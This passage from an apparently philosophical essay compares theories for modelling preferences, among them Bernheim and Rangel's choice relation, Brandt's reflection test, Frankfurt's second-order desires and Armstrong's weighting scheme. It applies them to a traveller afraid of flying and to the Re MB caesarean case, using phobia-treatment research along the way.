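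x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d), for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y.

The relation P* never runs in a circle, so an adviser who follows it will never recommend moving from x to y, from y to z, and then from z back to x as successive improvements. It also never ranks another available option above one the person chose on an occasion in G. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other relation with this second property ranks fewer pairs of options, so P* extracts about as much as possible from conflicting choices without overruling any of them.

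MB chose a caesarean under anaesthetic in the ward on the 15th, but chose to go without one when the anaesthetist arrived with the tube on the 16th. She chose each option when the other was available, so P* ranks neither above the other. If the adviser removes from G the occasions when she faced a needle or a mask, P* still ranks neither higher, because at about one o'clock on the 18th she refused the caesarean after hearing about the risks of the mask, which include inhaling the contents of the stomach. The judgment records no panic then. The caesarean comes out better only if the adviser also removes that refusal. If the adviser instead keeps only the choices she made when facing a needle, going without comes out better.

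Her cooperation on the 19th doesn't settle the question either. Under Bernheim and Rangel's definition, someone who chooses x over y must have been able to have y. She had lost her appeal, and the doctors could lawfully have given her the anaesthetic by force, so she arguably could no longer have gone without the operation. The Court of Appeal was cautious for a different reason, holding that although patients in some of these cases had been glad of the operation afterwards, this was not strictly relevant to whether they had capacity before it.

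Bernheim and Rangel consider several grounds for removing occasions from G. One is that the person usually chooses differently. MB agreed to the caesarean more often than she refused it, but she would probably have refused more often if the staff had brought the needle to her bedside twenty times. Bernheim and Rangel reject simple counting for this reason, and add that a rare occasion may be the one on which someone thinks best.

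Another possibility is to let the person decide which of her choices should stand. MB arguably did so when she told her barrister to appeal, since a successful appeal would have made her refusal binding. But she gave that instruction within about an hour of pushing the mask away, and someone would have to decide whether to count it. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a choice about choices is just another choice, made at a particular time and in a particular condition. Giving it priority is a judgement that the choices themselves don't support, and appealing to yet another choice to justify it leads to a regress. When a person's plans conflict with what they do in the moment, some economists trust the plan because it is free of temptation. Others trust the choice made in the moment because the person can feel the reward then, having only imagined it before. MB could likewise have said that only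 someone facing the needle knew how bad it was.

Bernheim and Rangel favour discounting a choice when the person failed to take in the available options. For example, American visitors to Britain get run over because they look left before stepping into the road, but nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. They are mistaken about their options, and choose well enough given what they believe. Bernheim and Rangel allow evidence from psychology and brain science to identify such cases, as they did in their earlier model of addiction. Dr F's testimony would probably qualify, since Bernheim and Rangel include cases in which a person's attention settles on a small part of what is available. But MB, unlike the visitors, knew what the mask was and what would happen if she refused it. Her case better fits another ground, which Bernheim and Rangel mention in a footnote: impairments that stop people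 from doing what they want. To use that ground, though, the adviser must already know that she wanted the operation and not the escape.

Being asked to choose may also be frightening. MB panicked as she was offered the mask, so she may have refused it more to end that moment than because she had compared ways of giving birth. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky argue in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024) that choices are an unreliable guide to welfare when the act of choosing causes emotions such as guilt or anxiety. They propose describing options by the sensations they produce and combining evidence from choices with people's reports of their well-being. That may well be sensible, but it means giving up the idea that choices are enough evidence on their own.

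### Does purifying preferences assume a rational agent inside?

Many economists who study irrational behaviour go further than excluding a few choices. They try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning power and perfect self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist corrects for the shell to infer what the inner agent wants. But psychologists have found no such agent, and advocates of purification never explain how the agent's reasoning would produce a consistent set of preferences.

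Their main example is a man called Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which the staff display more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, knowledge, reasoning ability and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much healthier the fruit is. If nothing in his reasoning determines how to weigh the pleasure against the health benefit, he makes no error by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. His choices would then vary with the display as Joe's do, and there would be no hidden preference for an economist to recover.

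Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying one energy supplier more than another charges for exactly the same thing. In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who already owned a mug wanted a median of 7.12 dollars to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at 3.12. This difference looks irrational too, but the experiment doesn't show which price is the mistake. On the view that every choice counts, an adviser would accept both prices, because wanting to keep a mug doesn't make anyone unable to choose.

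Hausman replied that he found little in the argument beyond the familiar objections that purified preferences are hard to discover and that governments should respect people's control over their own decisions. He also denied that anyone has to imagine an inner agent to see what Joe wants. If Joe cares in general about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health matters more to him than sweets do. This is a claim about the actual Joe, who can confirm or dispute it.

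Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered that Joe's regret depends on circumstances as much as his purchases do. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror and not hungry, but in the cafeteria he might equally have regretted leaving his money at home and having to eat the cheaper fruit. Asking Joe which setting shows his true self doesn't help if his idea of his true self also changes with the setting. They conclude that Hausman credits Joe with a hidden ability to weigh everything correctly, which is all they meant by an inner rational agent. Thoma (2020), discussing the book in which Sugden develops this criticism, calls it powerful.

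Two later papers try to avoid the inner agent. In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) distinguishes rationality as a way of reasoning from rationality as a structure that a set of preferences can have. An economist can check whether someone's preferences fit together without assuming that an inner agent reasoned them into order. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) doesn't assume that people have true preferences. He thinks people probably combine the many sides of their experience into an overall judgement only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. This partly answers Infante and colleagues, who had compared Bernheim and Rangel's method to purification because it discards choices made while a person's reasoning was impaired.

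The criticism seems more convincing about cake than about needles. SuperReasoner's choice varies with the display because his reasoning doesn't settle whether cake or fruit is better. Infante and colleagues agree that if he had concluded that fruit was better, he would have had the self-control to choose it. According to Dr F, MB had reached a conclusion and fully accepted the reasons for the caesarean. It also isn't obvious that MB was weighing things differently in the ward and in the theatre, as Joe does at the mirror and at the counter. If Dr F was right, she wasn't weighing anything in the theatre. The court therefore had to establish only that she could choose at some times and not at others, which didn't require finding a rational agent inside her.

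### Is capacity neutral about what people choose?

The view depends on being able to judge whether someone can choose without relying on disapproval of her choice. MB's barrister argued that the judges in Re L and in a case from Rochdale had failed to do this, inferring incapacity from the irrationality of the decision. The Rochdale patient had had a caesarean before and said she would rather die than have another. Her obstetrician thought she was fully competent. The judge, who had no psychiatric evidence and very little time, decided that a woman in labour who could accept her own death was not able to weigh anything properly. In Re MB, the Court of Appeal doubted whether he had the evidence for that finding. The patient changed her mind and consented anyway.

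The content of a decision also affects how strict the test is. The court held that the graver the consequences of a decision, the greater the capacity a patient needs to make it. A man so anxious that he can barely follow what a nurse tells him might have enough capacity to refuse a flu jab but not a life-saving transfusion. One can reasonably defend this rule, since graver decisions usually involve more to understand and mistakes do more harm. But under it, a patient in the same state of mind can pass or fail depending on what he refuses.

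Doctors also tend to examine a patient's refusal much more closely than her consent. Nobody appears to have questioned MB's capacity when she signed the consent forms on the 14th and 16th. Dr F believed that even when calm she could not see very far beyond her immediate situation, and that she understood the implications for herself and the baby less clearly than he would have liked. He still took her agreement to the operation at face value. The Court of Appeal discussed four earlier caesarean cases in which a judge had ruled on capacity, and in all four the judge found that the woman lacked it. This may be partly because hospitals go to court only when they want to override a refusal, and do so in emergencies, when there is little time for evidence on the woman's side.

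Yet the test does sometimes protect choices that most people would think terrible. The man in Re C kept his leg, although his doctors wanted to amputate it and he had a serious mental illness. The judges in Re MB said that a competent woman may let her child die to avoid a needle. Neither the decision in Re C nor the statement in Re MB would make much sense if having capacity only meant agreeing with the doctor.

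It is harder to distinguish someone who cannot weigh a needle against anything else from someone who has weighed it and finds it worse than everything else, because both push the mask away. The court could tell which was true of MB mainly because she had repeatedly asked for the operation and a psychiatrist had talked to her between refusals. Had she been equally terrified but refused every needle and every form from December onwards, she would have looked much more like a woman with a settled and lawful objection. So capacity can be judged without deciding whether a choice is wise, but the evidence for it often comes from the person's other choices, which makes a phobia hardest to detect when it has always prevented the person from choosing otherwise.

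### What this means for the traveller

The traveller bought her train ticket at home. She understood the fares and the timetable, she believes the accident figures, and she weighed 400 euros and nine hours against two hours of terror. On this view her fear was a reason and her choice counts, so her assistant should record that she is willing to give up that much money and time to avoid the flight. It shouldn't give the choice less weight because aeroplanes are safe or because other people would call the fear irrational. If it had to answer the job offer for her, it would decline, since avoiding twelve such flights matters more to her than the extra pay.

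But the assistant would do better to show her the job offer. By Sugden's standard, filtering it out before she saw it may have wronged her even if the assistant predicted her answer correctly, because it took away an opportunity. The same goes for the pill. Her past train tickets don't show whether she would accept if someone offered to remove the fear, and either choice would count.

Her conduct at the gate is harder to interpret. If she books a flight and then decides, with a clear enough head, that the visit isn't worth the terror, both choices count and P* ranks neither option above the other. If panic has driven everything else from her mind, only the booking counts. Even then, nobody may force her onto the plane. The doctors in Re MB could act because the matter was urgent and the operation was in the patient's best interests, and missing a visit to a sister is hardly comparable. The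 modeller also can't just substitute what a calm passenger would choose. Bernheim and Rangel discuss people whose anxiety attacks are both unpleasant and paralysing, and say that the modeller should ask what such a person would choose if she could think clearly but still felt the same distress. The traveller might then choose the train.

If she has never booked a flight, none of her choices are evidence against a preference for the train. This view would count thirty years of buying train tickets as thirty years of preferring the train, even if she had said each time that she wished she weren't afraid.

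## The view that a fear is ignored if facts and reflection would remove it

Suppose a traveller has taken trains for thirty years because she is afraid of flying. An adviser who doubts that she really prefers trains could ask what she would want if she had all the facts and had thought them through. The adviser leaves the fear out of the model if it would then disappear, and keeps it otherwise. The view is attractive because it relies on her own judgment, so nobody else has to decide that flying would be good for her.

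### Harsanyi's true preferences

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, which they show in their behaviour, from their true preferences. Manifest preferences may come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or emotions that make it hard to choose rationally at the time. True preferences are those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind that favours rational choice. Harsanyi was a utilitarian and wanted society to serve true preferences. He also held that a person's own wants are the final standard of what is good for them, so he concluded that someone who wants a thing that is bad for them must be going against deeper wants of their own.

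Harsanyi later discussed informed preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, using the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is best. Ron's informed preference is for medicine A, because he would ask for it if he knew the medical facts. The traveller is harder to correct because she already knows the accident figures.

Harsanyi saw that information would not resolve every case, so he added a rule that spurious preferences don't count. One of his examples is the neurotic who washes his hands many times a day under a more or less irresistible compulsion. Harsanyi calls the washing spurious because it goes against the person's true preferences. To class the traveller's phobia as spurious too, an adviser would already have to know that she truly prefers to fly.

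The requirement about state of mind is more useful here. It excludes a decision she makes in a panic at the gate, but not one she makes calmly at home, knowing she will be terrified for the two hours on board.

### Brandt's test

The philosopher Richard Brandt turned the same idea into a procedure in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt noticed many effective psychotherapies confront patients with facts and logic. Brandt concluded that facts and logic can change what people want, and that desires and aversions are therefore open to rational criticism.

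Brandt called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy, though it is not a treatment that clinics offer. The person confronts a desire by repeatedly picturing relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) lists what the person may draw on: the accepted science of the day, other facts that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic.

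Brandt ruled out most other ways a therapist might influence someone, including their own prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced states such as relaxation. Any of these could let somebody's values affect the result. A therapist who tells the traveller that brave people fly, or pays her to board, may well change what she wants, but that wouldn't show that her fear conflicted with the facts.

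Brandt defined a desire or aversion as irrational if it would not survive this procedure in the person who has it, and as rational otherwise. He applied the test to intrinsic desires, meaning those that persist when the person ignores all consequences. A passenger who dreads the aeroplane cabin itself, with no thought of crashing, has an intrinsic aversion, while one who avoids aeroplanes only because she expects a crash does not. Few people would deny that information can correct the second passenger.

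Brandt hoped philosophers could replace the word "good" with "rationally desired" and lose nothing worth keeping. Sennett doubts this because calling something good may also recommend it, while reporting that a desire would survive a psychological procedure does not. A modeller can set this dispute aside because a preference model needs only a workable criterion for what to include.

Brandt expected facts to change desires because he thought people learn desires by association. The philosopher Adrian Piper describes this theory, which underlies Brandt's test, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. On this theory, people come to like or fear a thing because they have met it together with something pleasant or unpleasant, and the response then spreads to similar things. They can unlearn the response by pairing the thing with the opposite experience, by no longer pairing it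 with the original one, or by reminding themselves how it differs from what they first learned to like or fear. The third method, discrimination, matters most to Brandt because a person can do it by thinking. He named four kinds of mistaken desire that such thinking might expose.

| Origin of the desire | Piper's illustration | A fear of flying with a similar origin |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief | Wanting to be a stockbroker to please parents who care more about one's happiness | Thinking that turbulence can easily snap a wing |
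| Advertising or culture instead of experience | Disliking a low-prestige job that is satisfying in practice | Growing up on films about air crashes |
| An untypical example | Expecting all dogs to bite after one did | A violent storm on one's first flight |
| Severe early deprivation | Craving wealth after a poor childhood | None obvious |

In a later essay for Fehige and Wessels's collection *Preferences* (1998), Brandt listed seven defects. Those he added include the influence of a temporary motivational state, overlooked unpleasant facts about the object, and suggestions by teachers.

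### Why phobias look like the best case

A phobia is by definition out of proportion to the danger, and many phobias begin in childhood, when a child may judge a whole class of things by one bad experience. A man who fears every dog because one bit him is generalising from an untypical example. If he often and vividly pictured the hundreds of dogs that have walked past him without incident, he might well stop fearing them. On this view, his fear would then count as a mistake, without anyone having to call it silly.

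The test also correctly keeps the neighbour's objection to flying. She objects because of emissions, and thinking harder about them would probably strengthen her objection. The test works for some biases too, since people sometimes revise inconsistent choices when someone points out the inconsistency.

A recalcitrant fear is harder to deal with, because it persists even though the person already knows the facts. Brandt has a partial answer, since knowing a figure is not the same as picturing what it means, repeatedly and at the right moment. A fear passes his test only if it survives that whole procedure, so coexisting with a true belief isn't enough. The fearful flyers studied by Mavromoustakos and colleagues rated disasters on their own imagined flights as quite likely, so some may never have applied the general figures to themselves.

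But some fears would presumably survive, and Brandt accepted that these would count as rational. Sennett quotes him as saying that some aversions and enjoyments may resist extinction because the person learned them so firmly at an early age, and that "By my definition these qualify as rational." The result is close to the reverse of what the view was meant to achieve. The adviser must count as rational a severe fear that began at age eight and that no argument can remove, while ignoring as irrational a mild fear of dogs that fades after an afternoon's thought.

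Sennett's other examples are a compulsive eater who knows the dangers to his health and an alcoholic who has lost his family, his job and his friends. If facts don't change what they want, their desires are rational by Brandt's definition. Sennett argues that it would be either speculative or circular to reply that neither man has really taken in the facts. Piper makes a similar point about a drinker whose desire isn't changed by medical research on the liver. Brandt counts information as relevant only if it would affect the desire, so the research is irrelevant to whether the drinker's desire is rational, even though it seems relevant to everyone else.

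Sennett traces the difficulty to Brandt's decision to call every desire either rational or irrational. One could instead use three classes: desires that reflection would change, desires it would create or strengthen, and desires it wouldn't affect. Those in the last class would be non-rational, like a taste for coffee. This is a sensible repair, and the traveller's fear may well belong in that class. But the modeller still wouldn't know which non-rational desires to include, since a taste for coffee belongs in a preference model and a terror of aeroplanes that reflection wouldn't change perhaps does not.

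### Too many irrational likings

Other critics worry that the test makes too many desires irrational. Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes someone who associated condensed milk with being cared for as an infant, and who as an adult craves it to the exclusion of friendship. The craving depends on an accidental association, and it might fade if the person kept the difference between milk and affection in mind. But most likings began with a similar association. Brandt himself raised the cases of Christmas carols and affection for one's mother, and saw that almost every learned liking would count as irrational if the test required only that the liking could conceivably fade.

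Brandt's answer was to count a liking as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it. Piper replies that there is no real distinction between what "would actually" happen and what could conceivably happen, since both concern imagined circumstances. If Brandt had written "will" instead of "would", the difference would be clear, but he would then have had to wait and see in each case before calling any desire rational.

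Piper's reply seems too quick, because an adviser can learn what would probably happen to a fear of dogs by looking at what happened to other people who had one. In the same way, we know that a sugar lump would dissolve in hot tea because other lumps have, even though it is conceivable that it would stay whole. But Piper is right that the view has a drawback, since the adviser cannot tell which desires would fade without such evidence.

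Under Brandt's answer, whether a liking counts as rational also depends on how hard it is to remove. Suppose a man told himself every evening that his mother was merely the woman who happened to feed him, and after a year his affection for her faded. It would be strange to say he had discovered that the affection was irrational. The fairground ride from Armstrong's research agenda raises the same problem. A rider who pictured the safety record vividly and often enough might feel nothing on the way down, and so lose the thrill he paid for. Piper concludes that Brandt has at best separated psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which is not the same as separating rational desires from irrational ones.

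### What counts as facing the facts

Brandt's procedure is supposed to contain only facts and logic, but Sennett thinks Brandt chose arbitrarily what to allow. Some therapies present information to relaxed patients because relaxed people seem to absorb it better. If they do, the facts and the relaxation work together, and nobody knows how much the facts would do alone. Brandt excluded relaxation but allowed repetition, vividness and good timing, which aren't facts or rules of logic either. For example, people can usually be reasonable in believing a statistic without hearing it repeatedly.

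Vividness causes particular trouble with rare dangers. An accurate film of every flight on the traveller's route last year would run for months and show almost nothing happening, while an accurate film of a single crash might last a minute. Both would be factual, but they would probably push her fear in opposite directions. She could hardly sit through a film that showed crashes and safe landings in their true proportion, so somebody would have to choose a summary.

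Loeb (1995) objects to Brandt on similar grounds, starting from how a person receives the facts. The view is appealing because a person's informed desires seem better than the ones they had before. Loeb argues that theories of this kind cannot account for that improvement, because they consider only what the information would cause. A fact can change what someone wants without giving them a reason to change, as when a detail about how a sausage is made puts someone off lunch with a friend.

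### What removes phobias in practice

Trials of phobia treatments give only indirect evidence about whether facts and reflection would remove a phobia. Clinicians want patients to recover, so they have little reason to limit a treatment to facts and logic.

Exposure has the best record. The *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety* (2014) make it the treatment of choice and associate it with a high degree of success. It tends to work better when sessions are long and close together, when the patient faces the actual feared object or situation in several settings, and when a therapist is involved. Someone with a fear of spiders might start with pictures, then move to a rubber spider, a live one in a jar, and finally touching a live spider. This programme gives the patient little information about spiders that they couldn't have quickly read.

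One long session may be enough to treat a fear. Wright, Tindall and colleagues (2022) reached that conclusion from a randomised trial with children, reported in *One session treatment (OST) is equivalent to multi‐session cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT)*. The Canadian guidelines are more cautious, because a meta-analysis they cite found that more sessions predicted better results. Even so, a long-standing fear that argument can't remove may still respond to treatment in an afternoon.

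That afternoon's treatment is very different from Brandt's procedure. In the trial *D‐cycloserine‐augmented one‐session treatment of specific phobias in children and adolescents* (2018), each child had a three-hour session and faced at least three feared things, such as a small, a medium and a large dog. The therapist also challenged the child's beliefs and taught the family about phobias, which Brandt would allow. But the session included modelling, in which the child watches someone else approach the dog and then joins in, and contingency management, which means rewarding progress. Brandt explicitly excluded reward, so if a child is no longer afraid afterwards, we can't tell whether the facts alone would have removed the fear.

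Treatment also fails to remove many phobias. In the Swedish study *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* (2025), 49 children with a phobia of dentists, injections or both followed a twelve-week online exposure programme with their parents' help, along with visits to local dental clinics. A year later, the researchers reassessed 42 of them. Dental phobia was gone in 19 of the 36 who had started with it, and injection phobia in 17 of 37. All the children received the treatment, so it is unclear how many would have improved without it.

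There is little good evidence on relapse. *Treating Multiple Chemical Sensitivity as a Specific Phobia*, a 2026 case report, summarises a meta-analysis by van Dis and colleagues of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which usually combines exposure with work on beliefs. According to the case report, CBT had medium-sized benefits for people with specific phobias straight after treatment and medium to large ones one to six months later, but there were too few good studies to say what happened after that.

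Few trials test attempts to change beliefs separately from exposure. *Recent developments in the intervention of specific phobia among adults* (2020) covers eleven studies of psychological treatments and describes CBT as roughly exposure plus work on changing beliefs, so a good result for CBT doesn't show which part produced it. Only two of the eleven studies used clinical samples, so much of this evidence may concern milder fears than the ones at issue here. The review *Single-Session Therapy by Appointment for the Treatment of Anxiety Disorders* includes a trial by De Jongh and colleagues that comes closer to Brandt's question. It compared an hour of restructuring patients' thoughts about dentistry with an hour of information, but that comparison can't show what exposure would have added.

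Researchers often treat fear of flying with a representation of an aeroplane instead of a real one, which is closer to Brandt's vivid picturing. Campos, Bretón-López and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy of an internet-based exposure treatment for flying phobia (NO-FEAR Airlines)*, compared a programme of images and sounds with a waiting list. Gottlieb, Doniger and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficacy of a Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy Treatment*, note that several earlier studies found lasting benefits from virtual flights, though in fairly small and unrepresentative samples. So a fearful flyer may improve without flying. A defender of Brandt could count this as some support, because the patient on a simulated flight repeatedly pictures something true about flying. But the patient also sits in a simulated cabin until the fear subsides, which is more than being reminded of a fact.

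### Does exposure supply a fact or retrain a reaction?

If patients learn something true through exposure therapy, Brandt could perhaps count it as an unusually vivid way of presenting evidence, and most phobias it removes would be irrational by his test. But if the therapy only retrains a reaction, losing a fear that way is no more evidence about whether the fear was rational than losing it to a sedative would be.

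*Virtual reality delivered exposure for fear of needles* (2025) outlines psychologists' two main accounts of how exposure therapy works. On the older one, habituation, the reaction declines with repetition, much as bathers get used to cold water without coming to believe it is warm. On the newer one, inhibitory learning, the patient forms new, harmless associations that suppress the old fear memory without erasing it. This resembles learning a fact, in that patients discover that what they dreaded does not happen, but the old association remains. Someone who has simply found out that a belief was false does not usually need a second memory to suppress the first.

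What the patient might learn also depends on the fear. A passenger who is afraid of panicking in the aisle has good reason to treat an uneventful practice flight as evidence, because she couldn't learn from accident statistics how she would cope. The traveller's case is less clear. If she is afraid of the aeroplane, one more safe landing adds almost nothing to the millions she already believes in. Clark and Rock observe that many people stay badly distressed after several uneventful flights, which also counts against the idea that they lack a fact about safety, since they had already experienced that fact several times. They may have learned less from it than they could have, for instance if they slept through each flight on a sedative, but then the way they encountered the fact mattered more than the fact itself.

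Research on treatments for fear of flying doesn't settle whether they work through retraining or by changing beliefs. *Aviophobia and its relationship to stress and epileptic-like symptoms* reports that low anxiety during a real practice flight is the best predictor of long-term success. Either retraining or a new belief that the flight is safe would explain that result. In the Swedish study, the children's negative thoughts about dentistry weakened along with their fear, but the drop in fear may have changed the thoughts rather than the other way around.

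Sennett's objection from overdetermination is that drugs, conditioning, psychoanalysis and facts can all change what a person wants, so the success of one method doesn't show what kind of thing the desire was. He suggests that beliefs are different, because evidence changes them through the normal process of forming beliefs, while a drug disrupts that process. Nobody has shown that facts have the same connection to desires. Exposure can also weaken reactions that people would rather keep. A trainee who spends a year around open furnaces may lose much of his fear of fire without learning that fire is safer than he thought.

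Sennett reports that Norman Daniels, one of Brandt's critics, thought the test too weak and suggested using stronger techniques on clearly mistaken desires. Exposure therapy would be a natural candidate, and many more phobias would fail the test if it were included. But an adviser would need a standard other than Brandt's to pick out the clearly mistaken desires. Most people would call the phobia mistaken, but not the affection for one's mother, before anyone had run the procedure.

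### The verdict on the traveller

The traveller's fear probably counts under Brandt's test as he wrote it. She already believes the figures, and the treatments with good evidence add things that he ruled out or that look more like practice than reflection. Her assistant could still encourage her to picture an ordinary flight several times, on a quiet evening and without praise or pressure. If the fear faded, it would have been irrational and she could take the job; otherwise, the assistant would have to respect the fear and decline the job.

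The assistant might be tempted to skip the quiet evenings and estimate the result. Let p be the probability that reflection would remove her fear. The twelve flights cost her 6,960 euros if the fear counts and nothing if it doesn't, so the assistant should accept the job whenever

(1 − p) × 6,960 < 5,000,

which means whenever p is above about 28%. The roughly 50% success rate among the Swedish children can't simply stand in for p, because those children had exposure. There is a worse problem. If the assistant accepts the job on the strength of this estimate and nobody ever takes her through the reflection, she makes all twelve flights in terror. That a fear would disappear under ideal conditions is no help to someone who has to board on Monday.

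Harsanyi's version can avoid this if the adviser includes her terror among the facts, as Bernheim and Rangel would. She would still want to avoid terror after any amount of reflection, even if she no longer wanted to avoid aeroplanes.

The pill is an easier case. Taking it could not be part of Brandt's procedure, because a drug is neither a fact nor an argument. But she may want it, and her wish to be rid of the fear would presumably survive reflection too. If the pill exists, the assistant should offer it and then the job. If it doesn't, she has an aversion to flying that facts cannot change and an equally firm wish to be rid of it. Brandt's test counts both as rational and gives the assistant no way to rank them.

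## The view that a fear is ignored if the person disowns it

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to rank the traveller's fear of aeroplanes against her wish to be rid of it. The wish is about the fear, and Frankfurt thought that people's wishes about their own desires show where they stand. A modeller who follows him asks whether the traveller wants to be moved by her fear and leaves it out if she doesn't, regardless of whether the fear is reasonable or whether facts would remove it.

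### The unwilling addict

Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as take the train, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. A person's will is whichever first-order desire moves them to act, and a second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be one's will. Not every second-order desire is a second-order volition. In Frankfurt's example, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and may even arrange things so that he can't.

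Frankfurt then compares two addicts with the same physical condition, both of whom always give in. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. Frankfurt argues that by taking sides, the addict makes that desire more truly his own, and can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel just as torn and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire wins. Pomona College's lecture notes on the paper also discuss Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted with his condition. He would take the drug whatever he thought of it, but he wants the craving to move him.

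Frankfurt was explaining free will, not proposing a method for inferring preferences. A modeller who applied his distinction would leave the craving out of the unwilling addict's preferences and keep it in the willing addict's. The modeller would also keep the fear of fire, because people want it to make them pull their hands away, and leave out the traveller's fear of flying, because she doesn't want it to keep her at home. This doesn't require calling any belief false, so the view suits recalcitrant fears better than Brandt's test does. Someone queuing for a fairground ride resembles the doctor, because he wants to feel afraid but doesn't want the fear to make him leave.

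Some fearful people may have no view about their fear. Most phobias begin in childhood and most phobic adults go untreated, so a man who is afraid of flying and has never flown may never have asked himself whether he would like to lose the fear. He is then what Frankfurt calls a wanton, at least about flying, and the modeller's only evidence is how strong the fear is.

### What a person values and what merely moves them

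Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, included phobias among his first examples of motives that can make intentional behaviour seem unfree. He explained them by distinguishing what a person values from what moves them. A person's values are the principles and ends that they would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as part of a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These values, together with the person's beliefs, produce judgements about what is best to do, all things considered. What moves the person usually agrees with those judgements but can differ from them.

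One of Watson's examples is a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She gives drowning the child no value at all, not even a small value that her love outweighs. A preference model that recorded the urge as a weak preference would therefore misdescribe her, even if it never led to bad advice. He adds that an urge to flee is part of fear and can persist whatever the person judges best. So the traveller can judge that flying is best and still be moved to take the train.

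Watson allows that an unsatisfied desire can give someone a reason to act, because it may make them suffer. But that is a reason to get rid of the desire, either by satisfying it or by other means, such as tranquillisers or cold showers. On this account, the train and the pill are two ways for the traveller to end the same discomfort, and she need not value either for itself.

He also recognises that people value some activities only because they have the appetites that go with them. Someone who enjoys dining would think it a loss to never be hungry again and get all their nourishment from flavourless capsules. Someone could likewise value the fear they feel on a fairground ride. An impulse that arises independently of a person's judgement can therefore still belong in the model if the person values having it.

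### Armstrong's weights

In his research agenda, Armstrong turned a similar idea into a procedure. He starts with what he calls partial preferences, which exist in a person's mental models. Each is a preference between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and has a weight for how strongly the person holds it. Because he looks for preferences in mental models, the proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal them doesn't rule out his method, though he accepts that treating these mental states as preferences is a normative assumption.

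People have few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the modeller has to ask about others. Armstrong would limit this to short hypothetical questions, because long conversations can create new preferences. The modeller then groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, puts their weights on a common scale and adds them up. The modeller also removes or qualifies preferences that depend on false beliefs.

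Before the final sum, the modeller combines meta-preferences in the same way as other preferences, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. Meta-preferences don't automatically override other preferences, so a faint wish to fit some ideal of behaviour need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

Armstrong gives no formula for the adjustment, but a simple one shows how it might work. Let w be the weight of a fear and m the strength of the person's wish not to be moved by it, from 0 to 1. The adjusted weight is

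w × (1 − m).

The twelve flights in the traveller's job offer cost her 6,960 euros at the rate implied by her train ticket, so w is 6,960. Suppose her wish to stop obeying the fear has a strength of 0.8 and her wish to trust her gut feelings has a strength of 0.2. Subtracting the second from the first gives an m of 0.6, so the fear keeps 40% of its weight. The table compares this with keeping the whole fear and with deleting it, for this job and for a second one that she could reach by train and that pays 3,000 euros more than her present job.

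| Share of the fear's weight kept | Cost of twelve flights | Net gain from the flying job | Advice if it is the only offer | Advice if she can also have the rail job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,960 | −1,960 | Decline | Rail job |
| 40% | 2,784 | +2,216 | Accept | Rail job |
| 0% | 0 | +5,000 | Accept | Flying job |

The disowned fear no longer stops her from accepting the flying job, but it still counts enough to make the rail job better. If she had only a vague wish to be braver, with a strength of 0.1, the flights would cost 6,264 euros. She should then decline the flying job, just as she should if she had never disowned the fear.

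Armstrong admits that fears people partly endorse are confusing, and the formula shows one reason. Suppose a rider's fear would naturally be 8 out of 10 in the queue and 9 on the first drop, and he would like it to be 2 and 7. He wants to keep a quarter of the fear in the queue and over three quarters on the drop, so no single value of m fits both. The modeller could use a separate meta-preference for each situation, since Armstrong allows conditional ones. But few people could say in advance how frightened they want to be, and a rider may only find out during the drop.

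*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic to the project, but warns more broadly that people often say things about how to reason about their own preferences that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out. Someone who has just lost their temper might sincerely say that they never want to be moved by emotion again. If the modeller gave that wish a high weight, it would reduce the weight of the person's affection for their children as well as their anger.

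### When people disown what they care about

In *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes this is stealing from Jim's owner, who has never harmed Huck, and he resolves to turn Jim in. When two armed slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck can't bring himself to give Jim up and says the man is white. Afterwards he blames himself for weakness, because he wanted to follow his conscience but acted on something he disowned.

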